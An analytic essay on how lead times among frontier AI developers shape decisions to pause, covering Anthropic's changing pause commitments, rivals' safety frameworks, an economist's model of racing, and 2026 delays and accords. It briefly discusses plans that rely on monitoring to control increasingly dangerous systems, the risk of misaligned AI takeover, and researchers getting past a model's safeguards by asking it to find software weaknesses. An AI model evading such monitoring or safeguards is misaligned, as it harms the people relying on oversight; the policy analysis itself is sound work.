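Countries have longer leads than companies. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined the United States having a two-year lead over China and spending six months of it making its own systems safe, though he acknowledged this might fail. The actual American lead is about seven months, so spending the same fraction on safety would take seven or eight weeks. No single American company could take that long, because its American rivals would overtake it first.

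### Plans graded by lead time

Safety researchers have tried to work out what a developer should do with a lead of a given length. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) graded plans for addressing the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The grades depend on how willing governments and companies are to act, and so on how much time safety work would get.

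| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |

A fifth plan, E, is for situations with even less support. The typical seven-week lead is too short for Plan C, even if the leading company were willing to use all of it on safety.

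*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a more detailed version of Plan C that two researchers worked out for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. In this plan, the company keeps advancing until its AI systems can take over AI research and safety research. It then pauses, spends most of its lead making those systems trustworthy, and hands the work over to them. It keeps some of the lead because the AI systems will also need time to proceed safely.

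The reason for pausing so late is that AI speeds up safety work. If AI made safety researchers three times as fast, a three-month pause would produce as much work as nine months at the old speed. The disadvantage is that the company must first get through an increasingly dangerous stage, relying on monitoring and restrictions to control its systems. The researchers accept some risk of losing control during that stage in exchange for more time later.

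A leader would pause earlier if its lead were unusually long. It would also slow down earlier if competitors progressed mainly by stealing its models and methods, because its slowdown would slow them too and the leader would lose almost nothing.

The researchers think the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably that misaligned AI takes over anyway, and they expect real companies to do something less sensible. They also discuss a more drastic option they call "self immolation", in which a leader would stop advancing, let rivals pass it, put everything into safety and give the results to whoever is in front. They think chief executives would refuse, but that people might later see it as the obviously right choice.

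Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is a similar playbook for a hypothetical developer whose only goal is to reduce the risk of a takeover by AI or by people. No real company has only that goal, and nobody could enforce the playbook. Real companies' promises are in their safety policies.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a policy of this kind. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and it committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The commitment always had an exit. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, describe how Anthropic widened it:

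| Version | Took effect | How rivals' behaviour could change Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
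| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic will adopt the strongest safeguards only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead |

Version 3.0 changed what Anthropic must do when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Someone could argue that it only made an existing condition more visible, because both 2.0 and 3.0 free Anthropic from the strictest requirements if a careless rival is at the same level. But under 2.0 Anthropic had to keep its safeguards high until it could show that a rival was careless, while under 3.0 it can keep them lower until it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Developers normally don't know what their rivals are doing, because they can't see each other's unreleased models.

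Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so Anthropic could slow down, fall behind, and leave the public no safer. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also value the new public list of safety goals and the regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. But they point out that a pause would have attracted far more attention than a report admitting that the risk is high. Existing protections stayed in place, and the main loss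 was in future protections, especially security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, which Anthropic now only recommends to the industry as a whole.

Anthropic has revised version 3 of its policy several times. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it (Anthropic, 2026).

### What Anthropic promises if it is ahead

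Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, contains the company's current promises about rivals. The two promises that involve delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, provided that the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

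METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which would put the company at about this threshold. The July revision made the threshold harder to reach, because it no longer counts as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors cancel out the gain.

For a highly capable model, Anthropic's duties depend on its rivals:

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
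|---|---|
| No rival will soon have such a model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those rivals' overall safety, and delay until it does |
| At least one such rival can't make that argument | No promise to delay |

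If even one rival is careless, Anthropic falls in the last row of the table. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards when it could adopt them at similar cost, but that promise doesn't necessarily include delaying to do so.

In the case described in the last row, Anthropic must still maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. If it goes ahead partly because rivals would create the danger anyway, it must publish a Risk Report that compares its models and safeguards with theirs and describes what it has done to press for regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't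 cover.

Even as the clear leader, Anthropic promises to delay only until it contains the risk or loses its lead. If it loses its lead first, it could continue with a model whose risk it has not contained.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written about rivals

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer produced a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the other developer has done this, announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

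The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, a promise Anthropic doesn't make in the same words. But if the least careful developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that condition with very few of its own. The condition about overall risk is therefore the more important protection, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that one.

Google DeepMind was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do much less good unless other developers adopt them too. It added that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic adopted a similar position a year later.

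These clauses allow a company to relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. Neither company has promised to slow down when it is far ahead. OpenAI's 2018 charter did promise that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. OpenAI has since responded to rivals' leads by competing harder.

### Could a lead of a few weeks trigger the promise?

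Anthropic doesn't define "significant", "soon" or "clear evidence". If it counted a lead as significant only when longer than four weeks, a company with a seven-week lead could delay for at most three weeks before the promise lapsed. If it set the threshold at two months, the promise would never apply to an ordinary lead.

The promise's wording also makes a delay harder to start than to end. Anthropic needs clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model to start a delay, but it can end one once it no longer believes its lead is significant. The evidence would rarely be clear, since even Fable 5.2's unusually large lead disappeared within eight days.

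Anthropic itself decides which scenario applies, though it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, approve the risk assessment, and the officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means. Anthropic also has conflicting interests, because a company that sells its models as the best in the world benefits from having a lead but can avoid a mandatory delay by concluding that the lead is small.

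Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk for themselves. A reviewer who sees only Anthropic's models can assess how dangerous they are, but not how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals.

The promise would matter most, and face its first real test, if AI-driven research let Anthropic pull far ahead, since it could then have the clear lead that Appendix A describes. But Anthropic would also have more reason than ever to keep going, because each month of lead would help it gain another.

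### Does pausing alone make the public safer?

Anthropic argues against pausing alone on grounds of public safety as well as profit. It says that if a careful developer stops and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

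Whether the argument works depends on how the dangers from different developers combine. Say a careful leader's next model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival's equivalent model has a 10 percent chance:

| | Careful leader continues | Careful leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Each model adds its own, independent risk | 14.5% | 10% |
| Only the first model to reach this level matters | 5% | 10% |

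If each model adds risk, a leader that pauses alone reduces the total risk, because there is one less dangerous model. Continuing would be safer only if the leader's presence made its rival much more careful, cutting the rival's risk from 10 percent to below about 5.3 percent. If only the first model matters, for example because whoever builds it can prevent later disasters, pausing lets the careless rival build it first and doubles the risk from 5 to 10 percent.

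Misuse looks more like the first case, since every model with weak filters gives criminals another tool. A single AI system that permanently took control would be more like the second. The argument against pausing unilaterally is therefore stronger for the most extreme risks than for the harms that most release decisions involve.

Pausing can also change what other people do. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious and might have led others to act. The AI2040 roadmap makes the same point about a leader that lets itself fall behind. A company that gives up billions of dollars is more convincing than one that only warns about risk.

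Rivals might slow down as well. In the race experiment described earlier, people tended to copy their rival's last move, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm may do best to slow down if it expects its rival to. Real examples are harder to find. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but after separate incidents. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders published a statement on limiting superintelligence a few hours after Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). They probably didn't write it from scratch in only a few hours, and they proposed limits on how far AI could surpass people rather than a delay at OpenAI.

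If a leader stops releasing models, its rivals may slow down even if they don't want to, because developers who learn from its releases or train on its models' answers will have less to copy. The effect is strongest on followers such as the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. It does little to slow a close rival whose own model is almost ready, which is the rival a leader worries about most.

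Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether but now favours slowing it down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says he thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models can, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

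### The race to the top

Amodei's reason for staying at the frontier is what he calls the race to the top. A leading company adopts a responsible practice, shows that it can still succeed, and pressures competitors to adopt the practice too. He says the pressure often comes through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice.

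He acknowledges that the strategy works better for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and he has listed nine decisions from the previous year that he says were commercially costly and made AI safer, including the delay of Mythos, strict filters against biological weapons and support for SB 53.

The spread of safety policies is the best evidence that the strategy works. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these frameworks also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and Anthropic had never led Epoch's index. The policy therefore spread while Anthropic was a credible competitor but not the leader.

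Zvi Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's more sympathetic critics, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and encourages competitors to join both. He thinks this is not worth it if the best current safety practice is still far from good enough. Amodei concedes that the race to the top on safety works to some extent from second place, so Mowshowitz sees less need to be first. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

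Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, made a related criticism of Anthropic in October 2026. His list of nine items, set out in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, included the weakening of the pause commitment, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled that comment better. He defended the change to the pause commitment by saying the company needed flexibility, and said the spending was ordinary business that predated his call for slower development.

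Both men can be right about the facts. Anthropic has made real sacrifices for safety and has also pushed the frontier forward, and neither list shows how much each action affected the total risk. Staying close to the frontier seems necessary for influence, because few companies would copy a developer that nobody considers a competitor. The case for being several months ahead is weaker, and being ahead is what speeds up the field. Setting an example can also do harm. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will copy the weaker pause commitment but not the Risk Reports.

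### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic slowed down that autumn without a clear public lead. On November 30, 13 days after OpenAI had roughly matched Fable 5.2, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that he blamed no particular incident and said Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

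Unlike the delay of Mythos, postponing training slows the next generation of models, so it reduces Anthropic's capability lead or puts it further behind. Amodei expects continued smaller-scale research to make up for some of the lost time but not all of it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, but it can use the model for safety work immediately. This rule limits a company's internal use of its own models, which most release policies do little to slow.

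Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the announcement. Outsiders never saw the original training date, Anthropic decides when it is ready to resume, and the company had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, just before its shares began trading. The delay also wasn't entirely new, since Anthropic had told investors in October that it was postponing a training run by more than a month. The blog concedes that this disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic could also check whether training has started, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

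Six weeks is also only a ninth to a seventeenth of the extra one or two years that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic no longer has a clear public lead, so it risks falling behind if it waits much longer alone. Amodei is asking Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself.

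## What would make waiting less costly?

A developer that waits loses mainly what its rivals gain in the meantime, so it loses less if they have to wait too. Most measures that companies and the American government adopted in 2026 let each company go as fast as it likes. The waiting periods that Amodei wants Congress to impose would hold American companies to a similar pace, though Chinese developers could use the time to catch up.

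### The same race with and without a common rule

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated how far a common rule could slow the leading developers. His *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* covers what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal companies each decide what share of their computing power to devote to research into stronger models, and keep to it throughout. Each devotes another 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

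A catastrophe at any one company would wipe out the business of all three. The hazard rises as models become more capable and as they improve faster, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the hazard at every later stage, so a slower takeoff is safer even though it lasts longer.

In the model, if the companies race, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that would earn them the most in total, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. Going that slowly requires cutting research from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent. Because computing power doubles every six months, a company that halves its research share finishes only four months later.

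Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company accepts it. Three companies deciding together would accept a month that cut it by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their money a month later. A company deciding alone wants a cut of 8.3 points, for two reasons:

- **Risk to others.** When one company slows down, only its own models get safer, so it gets a third of the benefit of a joint slowdown and still pays the full cost of its own delay. That triples the required cut, to 0.75 points.
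- **The contest.** The companies compete for a prize worth three times the rest of each one's business. A company a year ahead of two level rivals wins it with a probability of 55 percent instead of a third. The fear of losing the prize adds 7.5 points.

Gan then removes each cause separately. His formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months in the third row:

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
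|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Prize, but each company counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone achieves 91 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk. But if each company already counted all the danger it created, removing the contest would account for only 39 percent. The contest's share depends on which cause is removed first because the two multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every gain from speed, including its better chance of the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference and the risk to others for 35 percent.

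### The price of slowing down alone

If one company adopts the common pace by itself, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, which makes them about two months slower. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

The company that slows down pays heavily for this. Its rivals finish four years earlier, so its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. Gan's formulas give these expected payoffs, with the payoff from racing set to 100:

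| | Company that slows down | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 100 | 100 |
| One slows down alone | 80 | 210 |
| All three follow the common rule | 330 | 330 |

The careful company loses a fifth of its payoff, while its rivals more than double theirs because they face less danger and one fewer competitor. A binding rule would benefit all three companies, but none has an incentive to slow down first. A voluntary pledge to go slowly would also fail, because each company could do better by breaking it.

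### Sharing every finding

Another way to stop the race in the model is for every company to publish its research findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so working faster would no longer improve anyone's chance of the prize. Each company's research would also move all three forward together, so the company would bear all the danger its research added. Gan shows that the companies would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, without being forced to.

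In practice, companies are much less open than this. A company that delays publication keeps its head start during the delay, and any research it keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. Publishing the weights of a finished model also reveals much less than publishing the research behind it. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would receive the findings too.

No leader seems likely to give up its advantage voluntarily. Anthropic gave a safety reason for redacting METR's assessment, but the secrecy also preserves the rewards of being ahead. Sharing safety findings is easier to agree on and makes everyone's models safer, but it doesn't stop a rival from pulling ahead.

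### How much rests on the inputs

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain a race that fast, but it can't show that the prize drives real companies.

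The results are much weaker if the danger is smaller. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers it to 4 percent, and the contest explains 44 percent of the difference on average. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, the calibration fails because companies would spend more than half their computing power on research even with no prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for AI catastrophe, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff. The calibration also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months.

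The model leaves out sales during the takeoff period, so it probably overstates what a company loses by slowing down, since the company could use chips taken from research to serve paying customers. The model also fixes each company's speed at the start, so companies can't reward a rival for holding back or punish it for breaking away. The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable, but the comparison between one company's restraint and a rule for everyone is more reliable because it depends mainly on the careful company losing ground to the others.

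### Outside evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan for pacing AI development. Developers would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and speed limits, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Altman said OpenAI would take it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would cost them sales without slowing the research Amodei worries about.

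Evaluators inside every company could make a promise to wait believable by reporting whether each company was keeping its word. A company that stops using its newest model for research leaves no public sign that it has stopped. In Gan's model, a company improves its chance of winning the prize if it secretly speeds up while the others keep to a common pace. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Evaluators don't stop a rival from gaining ground, though, so by themselves they don't reduce what a company loses by waiting.

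Rivals would have to trust the evaluators, though, and Karpf gives reasons not to. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar pay from funders with a stake in Anthropic, they aren't independent, and if they earn much less, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its fraudulent accounts. These objections are weaker if a law requires evaluators and a public body chooses and pays them.

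### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised four layers of checks: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes all four in full. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

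The self-policing accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before.

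An audit requirement can reduce the disadvantage of waiting if audits take every company the same amount of time. The accord's requirement doesn't ensure this because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. One company's audit could take two days and another's two months, and the more thorough company would still lose the extra time.

Audits might still make models safer. In Gan's model, if audits pushed every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the companies would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent because safer models make speed less risky. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4 percent. If audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel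 between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement.

### Government access before release

If both companies in the running example gave the government the full 30 days of early access that the June 2026 executive order allows, the leader's seven-week window would open a month later but last just as long. If only the leader gave 30 days of access, it would lose most of that window.

Under a voluntary arrangement, the leader can't be sure its rivals will wait too. Secrecy makes this worse, because a company can't count on a rival to wait if it can't see what the rival has to do. The White House met the leading companies in early August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing the rules and that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

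Waiting is also harder on a developer when the government controls who gets its model. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that after the government restricted the preview of GPT-5.6, Altman accepted extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". If some customers get a model while others have to wait, the developer may lose the others to a rival for good.

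### The withdrawal of Anthropic's top models

The best available test of an imposed delay began on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

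The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Government researchers tested the filter, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day.

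Anthropic lost 19 days of Fable 5 sales. Those sales would have been worth about $190 million, or under 2 percent of second-quarter revenue, based on the model's 8 percent share of spending in July and Anthropic's second-quarter rate of sales. The loss was smaller by whatever customers spent on Anthropic's older models instead. The estimate could be too low if demand would have been strongest just after launch.

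Anthropic kept its place in the market during the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable. OpenAI, its closest rival, might have used that time to win customers with a newer model, but the government was also holding back GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it to the public eight days after Fable 5 returned. If OpenAI had been free to launch it in mid-June, Fable 5 would have returned to a market where a nearly equal model was already established.

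Together, these two delays worked somewhat like a common rule, though the US government doesn't seem to have planned them that way. They were also arbitrary, because the government published no standard and gave no notice. Customers abroad learned that it could cut off their access overnight, which gives them a reason to prefer open-weight models they can run themselves. Companies might reasonably object to these delays but accept equally long ones under known rules.

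### Liability

Liability raises the cost of deploying early rather than lowering the cost of waiting. Suppose two weeks of testing cost the leader $180 million, the lower of the earlier estimates, and have a 1 percent chance of catching a fault that would otherwise lead to a damages claim. The tests then pay for themselves only if the expected damages from that claim exceed $18 billion.

Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes from his November essay. He also says that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from claims, and that liability alone is not enough. Under a reasonable-care rule, a company that spent two more weeks testing also has a better defence in court, even if the tests missed the fault.

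Unlike a promise to wait, liability applies to every company that courts can reach, without any agreement between them. But it doesn't remove the gain from being first, so Choi and colleagues' remedy combined partial liability with steps to reduce the first-mover advantage. Liability also deters large companies more than small ones. Investors valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion in late November, so it could pay an $18 billion claim, while a start-up would go bankrupt and leave most of the damage unpaid.

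### The speed limits in Amodei's November proposals

The proposals Amodei published on November 30 come closest of these measures to a common rule. He wants legislation to require independent testing, embedded evaluators, and risk assessments, including for models that companies use only internally. He also proposes two limits on speed. The first is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. The second, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

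The waiting period would reduce what a developer loses by waiting, because its American rivals would have to wait too. A company that waited 60 days alone could lose all of a seven-week lead. The rule is still much milder than the one in Gan's model. During the wait, a company could keep developing its next model with its staff and its older AI systems, so a 60-day wait would delay that model by less than 60 days. The rule would slow companies most if AI came to do most of the research, which is the situation Amodei designed it for. The capability thresholds could stop a company altogether, but their effect depends on where legislators set them and who decides whether safety has improved enough.

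Critics of the plan disagree about its flaws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think it would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the limits on superintelligence OpenAI's leaders proposed the same day would change over time and come with shared safety standards.

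Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day Amodei announced, in the same essay, a six-week delay to the company's own training. That is surprising if waiting is as costly as developers say, but it is weak evidence. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, and these could have raised the price too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the rumours as unconfirmed. Investors may also have read the delay as a sign that Anthropic felt secure enough to wait.

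### Competition law and the White House

Developers could agree on a slower pace without waiting for Congress, but competition law makes that risky. Competitors who agree to delay better products look much like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He still thinks companies should voluntarily set common standards, because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

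American antitrust law leaves competitors some room to cooperate. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that qualifying research ventures and standard-setting fall under the rule of reason, in which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. He would therefore treat agreements on safety standards and research pace differently from agreements on prices or output. His model has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would lose more from slower progress than they would gain from safety. Gan also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise competition concerns. The accord's promises are about controls and audits, so companies that discussed speed at those meetings would probably take a bigger legal risk.

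Legislation would solve this problem, since companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with their rivals. President Trump opposes it. Mint's *Trump tells AI giants to ‘self-police’* reports that on the day he signed the accord, he said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and that the United States was "leading by a lot". Amodei, by contrast, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Trump's government has shown that it can delay a particular model within hours when it sees a security threat, but it refuses to do so as a general policy. Lotz expects calls for restrictions to grow as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

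### Whether a common pace protects the leaders

Karpf thinks all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. Amodei wants the government to require the kind of testing that Anthropic already does, so the new costs would fall mainly on others. Karpf would rather have existing regulators enforce existing law more aggressively than let the industry design its own rules.

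A speed limit favours whoever is in front when it starts. If every company had to work at half speed, a rival seven weeks behind would need 14 weeks to reach the leader's current level, so the leader's window would double without any extra work. The leader would lose less by waiting because of that longer window, which makes it hard to separate this benefit of a speed limit from the advantage it gives the leader.

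A ceiling has the opposite effect. If nobody may go beyond a certain capability until safety improves, the leader has to stop there while its rivals catch up. Amodei proposes both a waiting period, which would preserve a company's lead, and capability thresholds, which could erase it. A leader that supported only the waiting period would be easier to suspect of protecting its own position.

Gan's results complicate the issue for competition authorities. With two racing companies instead of three, the chance of catastrophe in his model is 53 percent, about the same as when three companies spend five times as much on safety. With four, it is 81 percent. Rules that drove out smaller developers could therefore make the race safer, even though customers would have fewer suppliers and the remaining companies more power. But this depends on Gan's assumption that rivals affect the outcome only by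 competing and adding danger. The model leaves out smaller companies that press the leaders to test more carefully, as Anthropic did with its 2023 policy.

### How long American developers could wait together

An American rule would not bind Chinese developers. On Epoch's scale they trail by about seven months, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If American companies stopped and Chinese developers kept their speed, the lead would last about seven months. If American companies slowed to half speed instead, it would last about 14 months, but the total delay would still be about seven months.

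This is far less than the 51 months of extra time that Gan's three companies would choose. His formulas give the following results for shorter joint delays, starting from the race at full speed:

| Joint delay | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| 7 months | 25 months | 59% |
| 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| 51 months | 69 months | 6% |

Seven months would lower the chance by 16 points, nearly as much as the 18 points from one company slowing down alone for 51 months. These figures include only the danger from the three companies. A Chinese developer that caught up and continued at full speed would add to that danger, so the real benefit would be smaller.

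The lead could also last longer than seven months, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy. Export controls on chips also affect how long it lasts. Amodei supports tighter controls alongside pacing, and according to Mowshowitz he asks Congress for three bills on the subject. A longer lead over China would let every American company wait with less risk of losing ground, without requiring an agreement among them.

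But the United States would then be asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. A joint delay of years would require Chinese developers to slow down too, and their government has little reason to accept a pace that preserves an American lead. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Either government could use the hotline to warn the other about an accident, but not to check whether the other was keeping to an agreed speed.
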